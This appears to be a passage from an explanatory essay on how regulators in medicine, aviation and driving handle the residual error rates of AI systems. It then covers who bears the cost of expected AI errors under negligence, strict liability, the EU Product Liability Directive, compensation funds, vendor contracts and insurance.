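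Recalls provide another, rougher check. Branda Lee, Patel and colleagues (2025) examined 950 AI devices that the FDA had authorized by November 2024. Sixty of them (6%) had been recalled, 182 times in total, most often because of diagnostic or measurement errors. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorization. Devices with no reported clinical validation had more recalls, which suggests that clearance by comparison with an older device lets some problems through. But a recall requires somebody to notice a problem, so a device that misses slightly more disease in one hospital than in another may never be recalled.

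Models also change after approval, because developers retrain them. In aviation, Military Aerospace's *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* reports, retraining raises certification questions that researchers are still trying to answer. The FDA has a partial answer, the *predetermined change control plan*, which Congress authorized in 2022. The maker submits the plan together with the device, and it has three parts:

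- a description of the planned changes, such as making the software work with a second camera;
- a protocol for collecting data, retraining, testing and releasing the update, with pass marks fixed in advance;
- an assessment of the risks and benefits of the changes, alone and together.

If the FDA accepts the plan, the maker can release any update that follows it without another submission. A change outside the plan, such as diagnosing a new disease, generally needs a new review.

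These plans have the same statistical problem as the office's abstention thresholds. If each harmful update has a 5% chance of passing the test by luck, a maker that tries 20 of them has a 64% chance of at least one passing. Reusing test images makes this worse, because developers gradually learn what works on those images. A good plan therefore needs fresh test data and some limit on the number of attempts.

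### Driving: a safety case

Carmakers already had a standard, ISO 26262, for hazards caused by faults such as a broken sensor or a software bug. ISO 21448, from 2022, covers systems that are dangerous even when they work as designed, for example because a camera mistakes a white truck for bright sky. Under it, developers sort situations by whether they are hazardous and whether they are known. They address known hazards by redesigning the system or restricting where it drives, and use testing to search for unknown ones.

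Developers can never finish that search, but they can use the share of unusual events they have recorded only once to estimate how far along they are, as with the birdwatcher's notebook.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends both standards to trained components. Developers have to specify what the training data must contain, check the data against that specification and keep monitoring the model in use. UL 4600, an American standard, covers the whole vehicle. It requires the company to write a safety case with evidence for each claim, as the owner of Sizewell B had to, and sets no pass mark for driving. Evidence that a car yields to pedestrians at night might include detection tests, closed-track trials and a count of near misses. The company also chooses indicators that would prove the claim wrong. If near misses exceed the stated limit, it has to revise the argument or change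 the car.

A safety case can include almost any kind of evidence, which is useful for a new technology but also lets a persuasive writer make a weak system look good. UL 4600 therefore calls for an independent assessor.

Governments differ in how much of this they require. UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, prohibits collisions that a competent and careful driver could have prevented. The driver modeled in its guidance takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk when another car cuts in, then 0.75 seconds to start braking. In January 2026, a UN working party agreed on a much broader draft regulation for automated driving and sent it forward for a vote in June. The draft would require a safety case, an audit of the manufacturer and monitoring of vehicles in use.

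Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 also uses careful and competent human drivers as its standard, and the government plans to have the full system working in late 2027. Germany has allowed driverless vehicles in approved operating areas since 2021. The US does not require federal approval before sale. Manufacturers certify their own compliance with vehicle standards, must report certain crashes involving automated cars, and can face recalls. States add their own rules, and California requires separate permits for testing and commercial service.

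### Waymo compared with human drivers

No US agency measures a driverless car's error rate before it goes into service, so the crash record afterwards matters a great deal. In 2025, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, mostly Waymo employees, published a peer-reviewed study in *Traffic Injury Prevention* covering 56.7 million driverless miles through January 2025. They took Waymo's crashes from its mandatory federal reports and compared them with human crashes in the same areas, on the same kinds of road and in the same kinds of vehicle.

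Waymo's cars had significantly lower rates of crashes with any reported injury, with an airbag deployment and with a suspected serious injury. The biggest improvement was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, where crashes with an injury were 96% less frequent (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%) and those with an airbag deployment were 91% less frequent (76% to 98%). Injury crashes involving pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists were also significantly less frequent. Waymo did not do significantly worse in any of the 11 crash types studied.

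The human benchmark is the most disputed part of Waymo's safety comparison. Federal researchers estimate that people don't report 32% of injury crashes to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate it uses for comparison. Without this adjustment, Waymo's injury rate through March 2026 would still be 73% below the human rate, instead of 82%. The insurance institute's independent estimate is 68% below.

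Critics also object that the average driver is too easy to beat, because the average includes drunk people and old cars without modern safety equipment. Even compared with people driving recent models, Waymo had 90% fewer injury claims over 25.3 million miles, according to a 2024 study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re. Whether drunk drivers should count depends on the purpose of the comparison. If robotaxis replace ordinary trips, the average driver is the right benchmark for the effect on public health. British law sets a higher benchmark, a careful and competent driver. If such a driver had half the average injury rate, Waymo's rate would still be 64% lower than that driver's.

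The study can't show much about deaths. At the US rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would cause about 0.6 deaths in 56.7 million miles, so even zero deaths would be weak evidence that the software is safer. The miles also come from several versions of the software, and nothing guarantees that the next version will be as good.

A system with a low crash rate can also make systematic errors. In late 2025, the Austin, Texas, school district counted at least 19 times that Waymo cars had illegally passed stopped school buses, some of them after a software update intended to fix the problem. No child was hurt, so the incidents didn't affect the injury statistics. Waymo recalled the software in December. This kind of error needs its own limit, as does wrongly refusing a request for urgent treatment.

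### Can any of this extend to general-purpose models?

Regulators in the three industries deal with residual error differently. Aviation regulators confine the model to a small job and put other equipment around it. Medical regulators allow a larger job but publish how often the model gets it wrong. Driving regulators, at least in the US, let the public use the system, and they compare its record with that of human drivers.

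All three start from a defined use. A retinal camera only photographs retinas, and a robotaxi has a map of the streets it may drive on. A general-purpose language model has no such limits. Its users may ask for a poem, a diagnosis or a change to a database, and its developer can't list the conditions in which it will work.

A model's error rate depends on how it is used. Suppose a model errs on 1% of routine requests and 30% of questions about obscure facts. If 1% of requests are about obscure facts, its overall error rate is 1.3%. If users come to trust it and that share rises to 10%, the error rate triples to 3.9%, although the model hasn't changed. A regulator that approved the model at 1.3% would have approved it only for the original mix of requests.

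The EU's AI Act reflects this difficulty. It requires developers of general-purpose models to document them, and developers of the most capable ones must also assess and reduce systemic risks, but it sets no maximum error rate. In the US, whether a product is a medical device depends on the use its maker intends. A chatbot whose developer makes no medical claims can therefore often avoid FDA review, even if thousands of people ask it about chest pain. In aviation, mefby reports that EASA's proposed Issue 03 treats artificial general intelligence as impossible to certify at present, but opens the way to ready-made language models in specific roles, with strict limits on how critical those roles may be.

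The medical method transfers most easily, provided that the approval applies to a use and not to the model. The claims office can define its use as typed claims on the current form, with known billing codes and a bill below \$20,000. It can then measure the error rate on a random sample of such claims and publish it. Another insurer using the same model would need its own study. A change control plan transfers too, since the office can decide in advance which tests a new version must pass. However, the vendor may update the model on its own schedule, whereas a medical device maker controls its own releases.

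Comparison with people also works for the office, because its examiners do the same job and the office can measure their errors. It works less well for tasks that nobody did before. If a model answers a million questions that people would never otherwise have asked, there is no human error rate to compare it with. Driving also has a common unit of exposure, the mile, and police records of the worst outcomes. Most office work has neither, and errors such as wrongly denied claims are less visible than crashes.

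Aviation confines learned components, and its limits on their inputs are the hardest to copy. A program can check that a claim has a known billing code, but it can't reliably determine whether the attached doctor's note resembles the notes the office used to test the model.

Confining the model's actions is much easier. The office can let the model read any note and still prevent it from paying more than \$500 without a second check, changing a policy or deleting a record. Those limits hold however strange the input is, as long as the model cannot alter them.

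## Who pays when an expected error does harm?

Limits on a model's actions still let some errors through. Suppose the claims model decides 7,000 claims a day and gets 0.28% of them wrong. The insurer has measured this rate, published it and adopted every check that seemed worth its cost. One day the model misclassifies an urgent request for treatment as an ordinary claim and denies it. The patient goes three weeks without treatment and suffers a lasting injury. The insurer expected about 20 errors that day, and nobody seems to have behaved unreasonably. Does anyone owe the patient compensation?

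An insurance policy is a contract, so the insurer owes the cost of any treatment the policy covers, even if it was careful when it refused the claim. But the policy doesn't promise to pay for harm caused by a wrongful refusal, so an injured patient will probably have to rely on the law of negligence or product liability to recover for the injury. The published error rate doesn't settle who pays, because people can know that a system sometimes fails without agreeing to bear the loss.

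### Negligence and the Hand formula

Under *negligence*, people pay for the harm they cause only if they failed to take reasonable care. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose and sank, Judge Learned Hand expressed reasonable care as a comparison. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it and L is the size of the loss. If a precaution prevents only some of the harm, its cost should be compared with the loss it would prevent.

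The office was not negligent in skipping examiner review of every claim the model decided, even if the patient's lawyer argues otherwise. Each review costs \$6 and, if examiners catch 70% of errors that cost \$400 on average, prevents an expected loss of only 0.28% × 70% × \$400 = \$0.78.

A narrower review leads to the opposite result. Suppose 50 of the model's denials each day concern treatment the patient hasn't received yet. One in 5,000 of these is an urgent request that the model failed to recognize, and the resulting harm averages \$100,000. Reviewing one of these denials prevents an expected loss of 0.02% × 70% × \$100,000 = \$14, which is more than \$6, so the office should have reviewed them and the patient has a good case. The overall error rate of 0.28% doesn't affect this result.

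Negligence liability gives the office a reason to adopt every check that costs less than the harm it prevents. Once it has done so, it owes no damages for the errors that remain. At \$400 each, the 20 daily errors cost \$8,000, and claimants bear whatever the insurance contract doesn't cover. Courts can also judge only the precautions that someone proposes. A lawyer can show that the office should have reviewed 50 denials, but can hardly show that the model's vendor should have spent another year on research.

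Measuring errors can count against a company. In an experiment published in 2000, the economist W. Kip Viscusi found that mock jurors tended to punish companies more harshly if they had weighed the cost of a safety measure against the lives it would save. A jury may think an insurer that calculates the \$0.78 is putting a price on patients, even though Hand's formula requires that calculation.

### Strict liability

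Under *strict liability*, a company pays for harm from a defective product even if it took every reasonable precaution. If one bottle in a million has an invisible crack and explodes, the bottler pays the injured customer and covers the cost by charging slightly more for every bottle. Covering all \$8,000 of the claims office's daily losses this way would cost about \$1.14 per claim.

Under strict liability, a \$6 review that saves \$0.78 still isn't worthwhile, because paying the damages is cheaper. But the company now gains from any way to reduce errors that costs less than the damages it prevents, including research that no court would have demanded. It also has to count the harm when it decides how much work to give the model, a point the legal economist Steven Shavell developed in 1980. The disadvantage is that a company may withdraw a useful product if it can't charge enough to cover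 the damages. Customers also have less reason to be careful, unless courts reduce their compensation when they were partly at fault.

It isn't clear that the law would treat a wrong output like a cracked bottle. US courts generally distinguish a *manufacturing defect*, where one unit departs from its intended design, from a *design defect*, where every unit matches the design but a reasonable alternative would have been safer. Liability for a manufacturing defect is strict. For a design defect, the injured person usually has to show that the better design was worth its cost, a test close to Hand's formula.

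When the claims model wrongly denies a claim while running exactly as built, the error looks like a design defect, since every copy of the model is identical. The patient's lawyer could argue that the vendor intended the model to make correct decisions, so each wrong decision departs from the design and counts as a manufacturing defect. If courts accept this argument, the vendor pays for residual errors. Otherwise, "strict" liability may give the patient little more than negligence does.

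### The cheapest cost avoider

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that accident law should minimize the total cost of accidents and of avoiding them. One way is to make the *cheapest cost avoider* pay, meaning whoever could have prevented the accident at the lowest cost. A court then doesn't have to decide how much care was reasonable, because the party that pays has every reason to work that out itself.

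In the claims office, the cheapest avoider depends on the error. If the vendor releases an update that swaps two fields on the form, the vendor should pay, because it could have caught the error with one \$500 test, while its 40 insurance customers would have spent \$20,000 in total to each run the same test. If the office set its confidence threshold too loosely, the office should pay. The clinic may be the cheapest avoider of errors caused by its illegible handwriting. The patient almost never is, since she can't see the model's scores or correct its reading of the form.

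The weakness of this approach is that somebody has to identify the cheapest avoider. If the vendor and the office blame each other, doing so may take as much evidence as a negligence case.

### Europe's new product liability rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) extends strict liability to software, including AI systems. It covers products that first go on sale or into use after December 8, 2026. (The original text gave December 9, and Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) notes the correction.) Older products stay under the 1985 rules, but a substantial update can bring them under the new law.

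The directive makes manufacturers liable, including companies that sell a product under their own brand or build one for their own use. An insurer that built its own claims model would count as a manufacturer, but one that only used a vendor's model probably would not. The directive exempts open-source software developed or supplied outside commercial activity.

Under the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), in the version prepared for signature, the injured person must prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that "a person is entitled to expect" or that the law requires. According to the preamble, courts should judge this by what the public at large may expect, not by what a particular user expected.

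Only some kinds of damage count. If the other conditions were met, the directive would treat these losses as follows:

| Loss | Covered? |
|---|---|
| A patient's condition worsens without treatment | Yes |
| A patient develops a medically recognized psychological illness | Yes |
| An AI agent deletes somebody's family photographs | Yes, if restoring them costs money |
| An AI agent deletes a clinic's business records | No |
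| The model denies a valid \$600 claim | No, because the loss is purely financial |
| The model denies more claims from one ethnic group | No, though discrimination law may apply |

Most of the claims office's errors cost people only money, so the directive wouldn't cover them. For the losses it does cover, the directive sets no minimum claim and no cap on liability. Gibson Dunn's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) notes that the old rules had a €500 threshold for property damage and allowed caps on liability for personal injury.

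The directive also makes defects easier to prove. If the patient presents enough facts to make her claim plausible, a court can order the vendor to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. That evidence could include audit results and records of each model version, and the vendor may have to compile documents that don't yet exist. If the vendor doesn't disclose it, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if an "obvious malfunction" caused the damage in ordinary use.

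Even with these documents, the patient may find it excessively difficult to prove what went wrong inside a neural network. She can show this difficulty without explaining how the model works. She then needs to show only that a defect is likely, or that it is likely to have caused her injury. The vendor can try to rebut all of these presumptions. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* notes that the directive doesn't define terms such as "obvious malfunction" and "excessive difficulty", and that Sweden reads the presumptions as a "de facto" reversal of the burden of proof.

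A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by proving that the defect probably arose after the product went on sale. But this defense isn't available if the defect comes from software, an update or a missing safety update that was within the manufacturer's control. Another defense applies if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. The standard is the most advanced knowledge available, not what the manufacturer knew, so a manufacturer can't use this defense just because it chose not to test its model.

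### Is a known error rate a defect?

The directive sets no acceptable error rate. The vendor could argue that the public isn't entitled to expect perfection from a model with a disclosed error rate of 0.28% of claims, just as people don't expect a blood test to find every cancer. The vendor could add that a competitor's better model doesn't by itself make this one defective.

The patient could reply that a warning doesn't make a defective product safe. According to the preamble to the European Union's Product Liability Directive, a manufacturer can't avoid liability by listing every conceivable side effect, and it remains liable for harm if it designs a product that can develop unexpected behavior. The vendor would also struggle to argue that the defect was undiscoverable, because it published the error rate itself.

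A court could decide the case on the error rate. The EU's Court of Justice did something similar in 2015 in a case about Boston Scientific's pacemakers and defibrillators. It held that if a group of such devices has an abnormal potential for failure, a court can treat every device in the group as defective without proof that the patient's own device was faulty. The new preamble has a related rule for products from the same series. Since all copies of a model are the same, one successful claim could make it much easier for other claimants to win. But if the court found the rate acceptable, the patient would get nothing.

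Alternatively, a court could look only at the output that caused the harm. An exploding bottle is defective even if the bottler's record is excellent, and a refusal of plainly urgent treatment might count as an obvious malfunction. The vendor would then pay for at least the most blatant of its model's residual errors.

Courts will probably look at the single output when any competent person would have avoided the error, such as a car driving into a parked truck. For difficult judgments, such as whether a faint shadow on a mammogram is a tumor, the system's error rate seems the more sensible test. The natural comparison would be with human experts, although the public may be entitled to expect more from a machine.

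The vendor may also argue that its model's answer is information, which the directive does not treat as a product. In 2021, the Court of Justice ruled that a newspaper was not a defective product even though its column wrongly told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes. Courts might treat a chatbot's wrong medical advice the same way. The argument is weaker for software that acts on its own output, as the claims model does when it denies a claim.

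### Which countries are ready?

EU countries have until December 9, 2026, to put the directive into national law. In late summer, Reed Smith counted three that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with draft laws, seven at an earlier stage and five with no known public progress. Germany has since finished too. Its parliament passed the law on October 8, and the official gazette published it on October 27 (Januschewsky, 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*). Austria had published a draft, but as of December 4 the government hadn't sent a bill to parliament.

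In general, a directive can't impose duties on private companies until a country adopts it. In countries that miss the deadline, an injured person would have to sue under existing national law, which courts must interpret in line with the directive as far as possible.

The national laws will also differ. Finland doesn't allow the defense that a defect was undiscoverable, while Germany and Sweden keep it. Draft laws in Finland and Sweden also seem to let claimants use the presumptions more easily, and it is unclear whether the directive permits this. Nicolas (2026), in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, expects that German courts will have to decide when a software error justifies compensation.

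In 2022, the European Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive that would have made fault-based claims easier to prove, which could have helped people with purely financial losses. The Commission withdrew it in 2025. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules in October 2026, while a leading center-right member argued that the AI Act is enough. The Act can lead to fines, but it doesn't provide for paying the claimant her \$600.

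### Other ways to divide the loss

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the company that deployed the chatbot paid. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced bereavement fares. The chatbot said that customers could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue date, but the airline's policy didn't allow applications after travel. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and ordered it to pay about C\$812, including interest and fees. The tribunal rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions.

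The decision does not bind other courts, and it does not settle how a known error rate affects liability. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about the nature of its chatbot. A company that could show careful testing and an error rate of 0.28% might have won, because the claim was based on negligence.

In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a jury divided the blame for a fatal crash between the driver and the manufacturer. 凤凰网's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the case. In 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla in Florida with its Autopilot driver assistance on when he bent down to look for his phone. The car ran a stop sign at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo. In August 2025, a federal jury found Tesla 33% responsible and held it liable for about \$43 million in compensation and another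 \$200 million in punitive damages.

Tesla's appeal was still pending in July 2026, when the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia filed a brief supporting it. They asked the court to overturn the verdict, or at least to limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, which would reduce them to about \$129 million. They argued that excessive punitive damages discourage useful innovation.

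Tesla's \$43 million was only its share of the compensation, which totaled about \$129 million. Under the EU directive, a driver's carelessness doesn't reduce what the manufacturer of a defective car owes anyone else. The manufacturer would owe the victims the full amount and could then try to recover part of it from the driver.

Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 is designed to get compensation to victims quickly. If an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer pays, and the victim doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless or that the software was defective. The insurer can then claim the money from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes an authorized company answerable to regulators for how the car drives itself, and protects the person in the driver's seat from prosecution for most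 offenses that result from how the system drives.

This arrangement suits residual errors well because the victim's compensation doesn't depend on whether the error was reasonable. That question still matters when the insurer tries to recover its money. If the software isn't legally defective and nobody was negligent, the insurer bears the loss and passes it on through premiums.

The US vaccine compensation program replaces most lawsuits with a fund. Even a properly made vaccine seriously harms a few people, and lawsuits were driving manufacturers out of the market when Congress created the program in 1986. Manufacturers pay into the fund through a tax on each dose, set at 75 cents for every disease the vaccine prevents. An injured person doesn't have to prove fault or a defect. In 2011, the Supreme Court ruled that the law bars lawsuits claiming that a manufacturer could have designed a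 safer vaccine.

A fund compensates people for harm society has decided to accept, but a flat tax gives manufacturers no reason to reduce that harm, so regulators have to press them to do it. A fund for AI errors could instead charge each company according to its measured error rate. At an error rate of 0.28% and \$400 per error, the claims office would owe about \$1.12 per claim, and halving the error rate would halve the levy. This would require trustworthy audits, because every company would want its measured rate to be low.

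### Blaming the reviewer

A company can also blame the person who was supposed to catch the error. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this person a *moral crumple zone*. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, a reviewer with little real control can take the blame for a system's failure and protect the company.

In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. Federal investigators found that the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at a phone. They also criticized Uber for assessing risks inadequately and doing too little to address drivers' complacency. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of probation.

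Vasquez was inattentive, and protecting reviewers from all blame would remove one reason for them to pay attention. But a company that relies on a person to watch a mostly reliable machine for hours should expect that person's attention to lapse. Article 14 of the AI Act requires that overseers be able to override a system, yet an examiner with an override button also needs the time and information to use it well.

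The claims office can judge its examiners more fairly because it plants known errors among their cases. If examiners normally catch 70% of these, one who misses 30% is doing as well as the office can expect, and the office should count the missed errors as part of its system's error rate. An examiner who catches only 20% may have been careless or had twice as many cases as everyone else.

Employers generally pay for their employees' negligence at work, so the examiner usually doesn't pay, though their job and reputation are still at risk. Under the EU directive, the vendor can't reduce what it owes the patient by blaming the examiner, but it may try to recover money from the office.

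### What the vendor's contract covers

Under standard contracts, the vendor is unlikely to pay for its own mistakes. OpenAI's consumer terms from December 2024, for example, limit its liability to the greater of \$100 or what the customer paid in the previous 12 months. They also disclaim any promise that outputs are accurate. Business contracts commonly have a similar cap based on a year's fees and exclude indirect losses such as lost profits.

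Suppose the office pays its vendor \$240,000 a year, and the update that swaps two fields causes 10,000 wrong decisions in one day. If each costs the office \$200, it loses \$2 million. If the vendor's liability is capped at one year's fees, the office recovers at most 12% of that loss. The cap also weakens the vendor's incentive to run the \$500 test that would have prevented the error.

An *indemnity* is a promise to cover another party's losses from a particular cause. Large model providers often offer business customers an indemnity against copyright claims, but it doesn't cover losses from a misread bill. Companies that deploy AI may pass losses on to their own customers. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), JPMorgan leaves losses caused by its AI agent with the client. The EU directive wouldn't change that, because it excludes purely financial losses.

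No contract can limit what the manufacturer owes an injured person for injuries and other damage that the directive covers, but the companies can still divide the cost among themselves. For example, a manufacturer that builds a small company's software into a larger product can agree to waive its right to recover money from that company.

A large customer could negotiate payments tied to the error rate, such as \$200 for every error above an agreed number. But the errors are hard to measure. If the office audits one in 50 of the model's decisions, each error it finds represents about 50 errors, so one unlucky find could add \$10,000 to the vendor's bill. The contract should therefore require payment only when the audit finds too many errors to be explained by chance.

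### Will an insurer cover the rest?

Until recently, many business insurance policies didn't mention AI, so they covered losses from it by default. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) describes how this "silent AI" cover is ending in the US. In January 2026, the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy wording, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. An insurer that adds form CG 40 47 to a general liability policy no longer covers bodily injury, property damage, or personal and advertising injury "arising out of" generative AI.

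The form defines generative AI broadly, as a machine-learning system or model trained on data that can create content or responses. It is unclear whether that includes a claims model that outputs only a decision and an amount, or how closely the AI must be connected to the harm. If an engineer uses a chatbot to help design a ladder and the ladder collapses, the insurer could argue that the injury arose out of generative AI. US courts often interpret "arising out of" broadly, which would favor the insurer.

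Even without an AI exclusion, general liability policies wouldn't normally cover a wrongly denied \$600 claim, because the loss is purely financial. Professional liability insurance might, but insurers are starting to add AI exclusions there too. In 2025, the insurer W. R. Berkley drafted an "absolute" AI exclusion for several kinds of policy, including professional liability.

Insurers can cover AI errors when the losses are independent. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 customers, each with an independent 1% chance a year of a \$1 million loss from an AI error. The expected total is \$10 million a year, and the total will exceed \$20 million in fewer than one year in 500, so the insurer can set a price and hold enough in reserve.

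Now suppose that all 1,000 customers use the same model, and that a tenth of each customer's risk comes from faults that affect everyone at once. This is the common-cause failure that limits voting among models. The expected total is still \$10 million, but one year in 1,000 brings a loss of about \$1 billion. With N customers, a yearly chance p of a loss of size L, and a correlation ρ between customers, the standard deviation of the total is

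L × √(N × p × (1 − p) × (1 + (N − 1)ρ))

The standard deviation of total losses is about \$3 million (31% of the expected total) if losses are independent, but about \$32 million (more than three times the expected total) if ρ = 0.1. Insurers usually reduce their relative risk by finding more customers. With 10,000 customers, the standard deviation falls to 10% of the expected total if losses are independent. If ρ = 0.1, it stays at more than three times the expected total, and the worst year now costs \$10 billion.

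Insurers also have little loss history from which to estimate p or ρ. Lyons gives the example of a badly calibrated vision system that approves a factory's entire defective production run, so one error leads to thousands of identical claims. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the *Financial Times* in 2025 that the industry could absorb a loss of several hundred million dollars at one company, but not a mistake by one AI provider that causes thousands of losses at once.

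The insurance industry responded to hacking in much the same way about 20 years ago, excluding the risk from ordinary policies and then selling separate cyber insurance. Specialist AI insurance already exists. The reinsurer Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018, and in 2025 the start-up Armilla began offering cover through insurers at Lloyd's of London. Armilla's policy can pay out when a model performs worse than expected, for example if a chatbot's accuracy drops from 95% to 85%.

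Such a policy would leave the claims office to pay for its expected errors, which makes sense because insuring them would cost more. Twenty errors a day at \$200 each cost \$4,000, and an insurer that covered them would have to charge that plus its own expenses and profit. The office needs insurance for a day when an update causes 10,000 errors.

Even then, the payout may depend on what the policy counts as one *occurrence*, its term for an insured event. Suppose the office has to pay the first \$10,000 of each occurrence. If the faulty update is one occurrence, the insurer pays \$1.99 million of the \$2 million loss, provided the policy's limit is high enough. If each wrong decision is a separate occurrence costing \$200, the insurer pays nothing. The manager should settle this wording before she buys the policy.
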